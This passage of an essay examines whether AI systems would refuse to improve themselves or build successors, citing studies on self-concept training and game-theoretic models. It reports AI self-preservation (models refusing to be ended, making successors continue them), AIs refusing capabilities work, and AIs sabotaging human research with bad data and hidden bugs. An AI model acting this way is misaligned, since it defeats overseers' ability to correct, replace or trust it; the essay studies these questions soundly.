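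Simple goals may be easier to preserve than complicated ones. If so, an AI that cares about many human values would have to be cautious, while one with a crude goal could go ahead. Salib's point about learned goals weakens this reply for neural networks, where even a simple goal may be hard to find in the weights. The reply applies better to a system that designs a successor with explicitly written goals. A commenter on *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* suggests that a system that values growing capability for its own sake would be even less cautious. Almost any successor would share that goal, so the original system would only need to avoid destroying the conditions for further growth.

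### Systems that don't care about surviving

An AI that is indifferent to its own survival might still refuse to build a successor. If its goal is to protect a forest, it has reason not to build one that would cut the trees down, but it has reason to accept being replaced by one that would protect the forest better. Salib's argument therefore assumes that the AI has lasting goals, but not that it has a survival instinct. An AI without lasting goals has neither this reason to refuse nor Omohundro's reason to improve itself without being asked, so what it does depends on its instructions.

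Training can shift what models choose in such cases, even without teaching them to value anything. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined what the model means by "I" but contained no wishes, plans or value judgements. They then had the models choose among options in written scenarios. In one, a maintainer proposes to end the thing the model identifies with. In another, the model decides whether its more capable successor will follow the human operator, obey the old model or continue it.

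| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it (points) | Makes the successor its continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 4% |
| The weights | 45 | 11% |
| The running process | 52 | 10% |
| The model family | 27 | 48% |
| The goal | 8 | 44% |
| The preferences | 24 | 43% |

Without the extra training, the models chose a successor that follows the operator 96% of the time, which is closer to indifference than to the worried AI Salib describes. After training, the models protected what they identified with and became more willing to approve many other changes. The results are averages over multiple-choice answers from models without tools, with one training run per version. Nobody has tested whether the models would act on their answers.

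### Rivals and developers

If 99 out of 100 AI systems refuse out of caution to build a successor, the hundredth can still build one. Salib hopes that AIs could coordinate better than people, because they might be able to show each other their code and predict the choices of exact copies, and because there might be few of them at first.

How hard that coordination would be depends on the risk. Conitzer models two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and causes expected damage r to both. His formulas give these outcomes:

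| Damage r | If the damage from two processes adds up | If two do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Each does best by matching the other |

The middle row of the second column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by starting whether or not the other does. The bottom right case is easier to solve, because both players are better off if neither starts, and neither then has a reason to start alone. But if one player expects the other to start, it expects the damage to happen anyway and may as well start too and take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours lighting candles in a house that might be extremely flammable.

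In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim hopes that AI systems will find reasons to hold back even if people don't. He argues that a model working on its successor is helping to replace itself, without good evidence that the successor will share its goals. One commenter on the essay's forum version recalls a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result. Such exercises mostly show how people reason when they imagine themselves in an AI's place. Another commenter objects that AIs would face the same pressures as people, including the thought that a rival company's AI will continue anyway and the temptation to believe that their alignment methods are good enough.

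An AI that refuses to improve itself can still be replaced by its developer's next model, since, as Salib points out, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI thinks its own improved version has a 60% chance of keeping its goals and the developer's next model has a 20% chance. Improving itself is then the better bet for preserving its goals, despite the 40% risk of failure. Salib also describes another option, in which AIs sabotage human research with bad data and hidden bugs. That would slow self-improvement, but it would itself be a serious safety failure.

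A developer can also train the refusals away. Manheim accepts that companies could keep trying until a model complies, though he expects this to be harder if the model can tell training tasks from real ones. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) proposes a more durable restraint, an agent design in which uncertainty about a changed self creates a penalty for large modifications. Doubling the size of a change to how the agent perceives the world quadruples the lower bound on this penalty. However, the restraint weakens in a crisis, which might include an AI facing replacement or defeat by a rival. The simulations used models with at most 1,738 parameters, so they provide little evidence about large networks.

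### Editing weights or building a successor

In a reply to critics, Salib argues that editing oneself and building a successor carry the same risk, because in either case the new system may have different goals and wouldn't want to change them back. He is right that neither method guarantees the same goals, but editing has some practical advantages for a cautious system.

An edit can leave almost all of a network unchanged, whereas a model trained from scratch forms its goals anew. A commenter on Manheim's essay adds that an AI could use the methods that produced it, which already work for a system of its kind, and could experiment on itself as a running program. But small edits can have wide effects. Astra's edit to stop a small model from looping in maths also made it much better at following instructions, and an edit could affect a system's goals just as unexpectedly.

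The original can also stay in charge while it tests an edited copy, as Qwen3.5-27B did. This answers Salib's worry about changing back, because the copy has no power until the original approves it. But if the tests compare each version only with the previous one and miss any change in goals smaller than 1%, a hundred such changes in the same direction could add up to a complete change. Comparing every version with the first would catch this, but the first version would then have to keep judging systems more capable than itself.

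A system's idea of what it is might also affect its choice. In Hao and Ho's training material, a model that identifies with its weights becomes a different individual if those weights change. Such a model would have reason to refuse edits to itself, but that reason wouldn't apply to helping build a separate successor. A model that identifies with its goal could accept either, provided the goal survived. Hao and Ho asked about replacing and deleting a whole set of weights, so it is still unknown how these models would respond to a small edit to their own weights.
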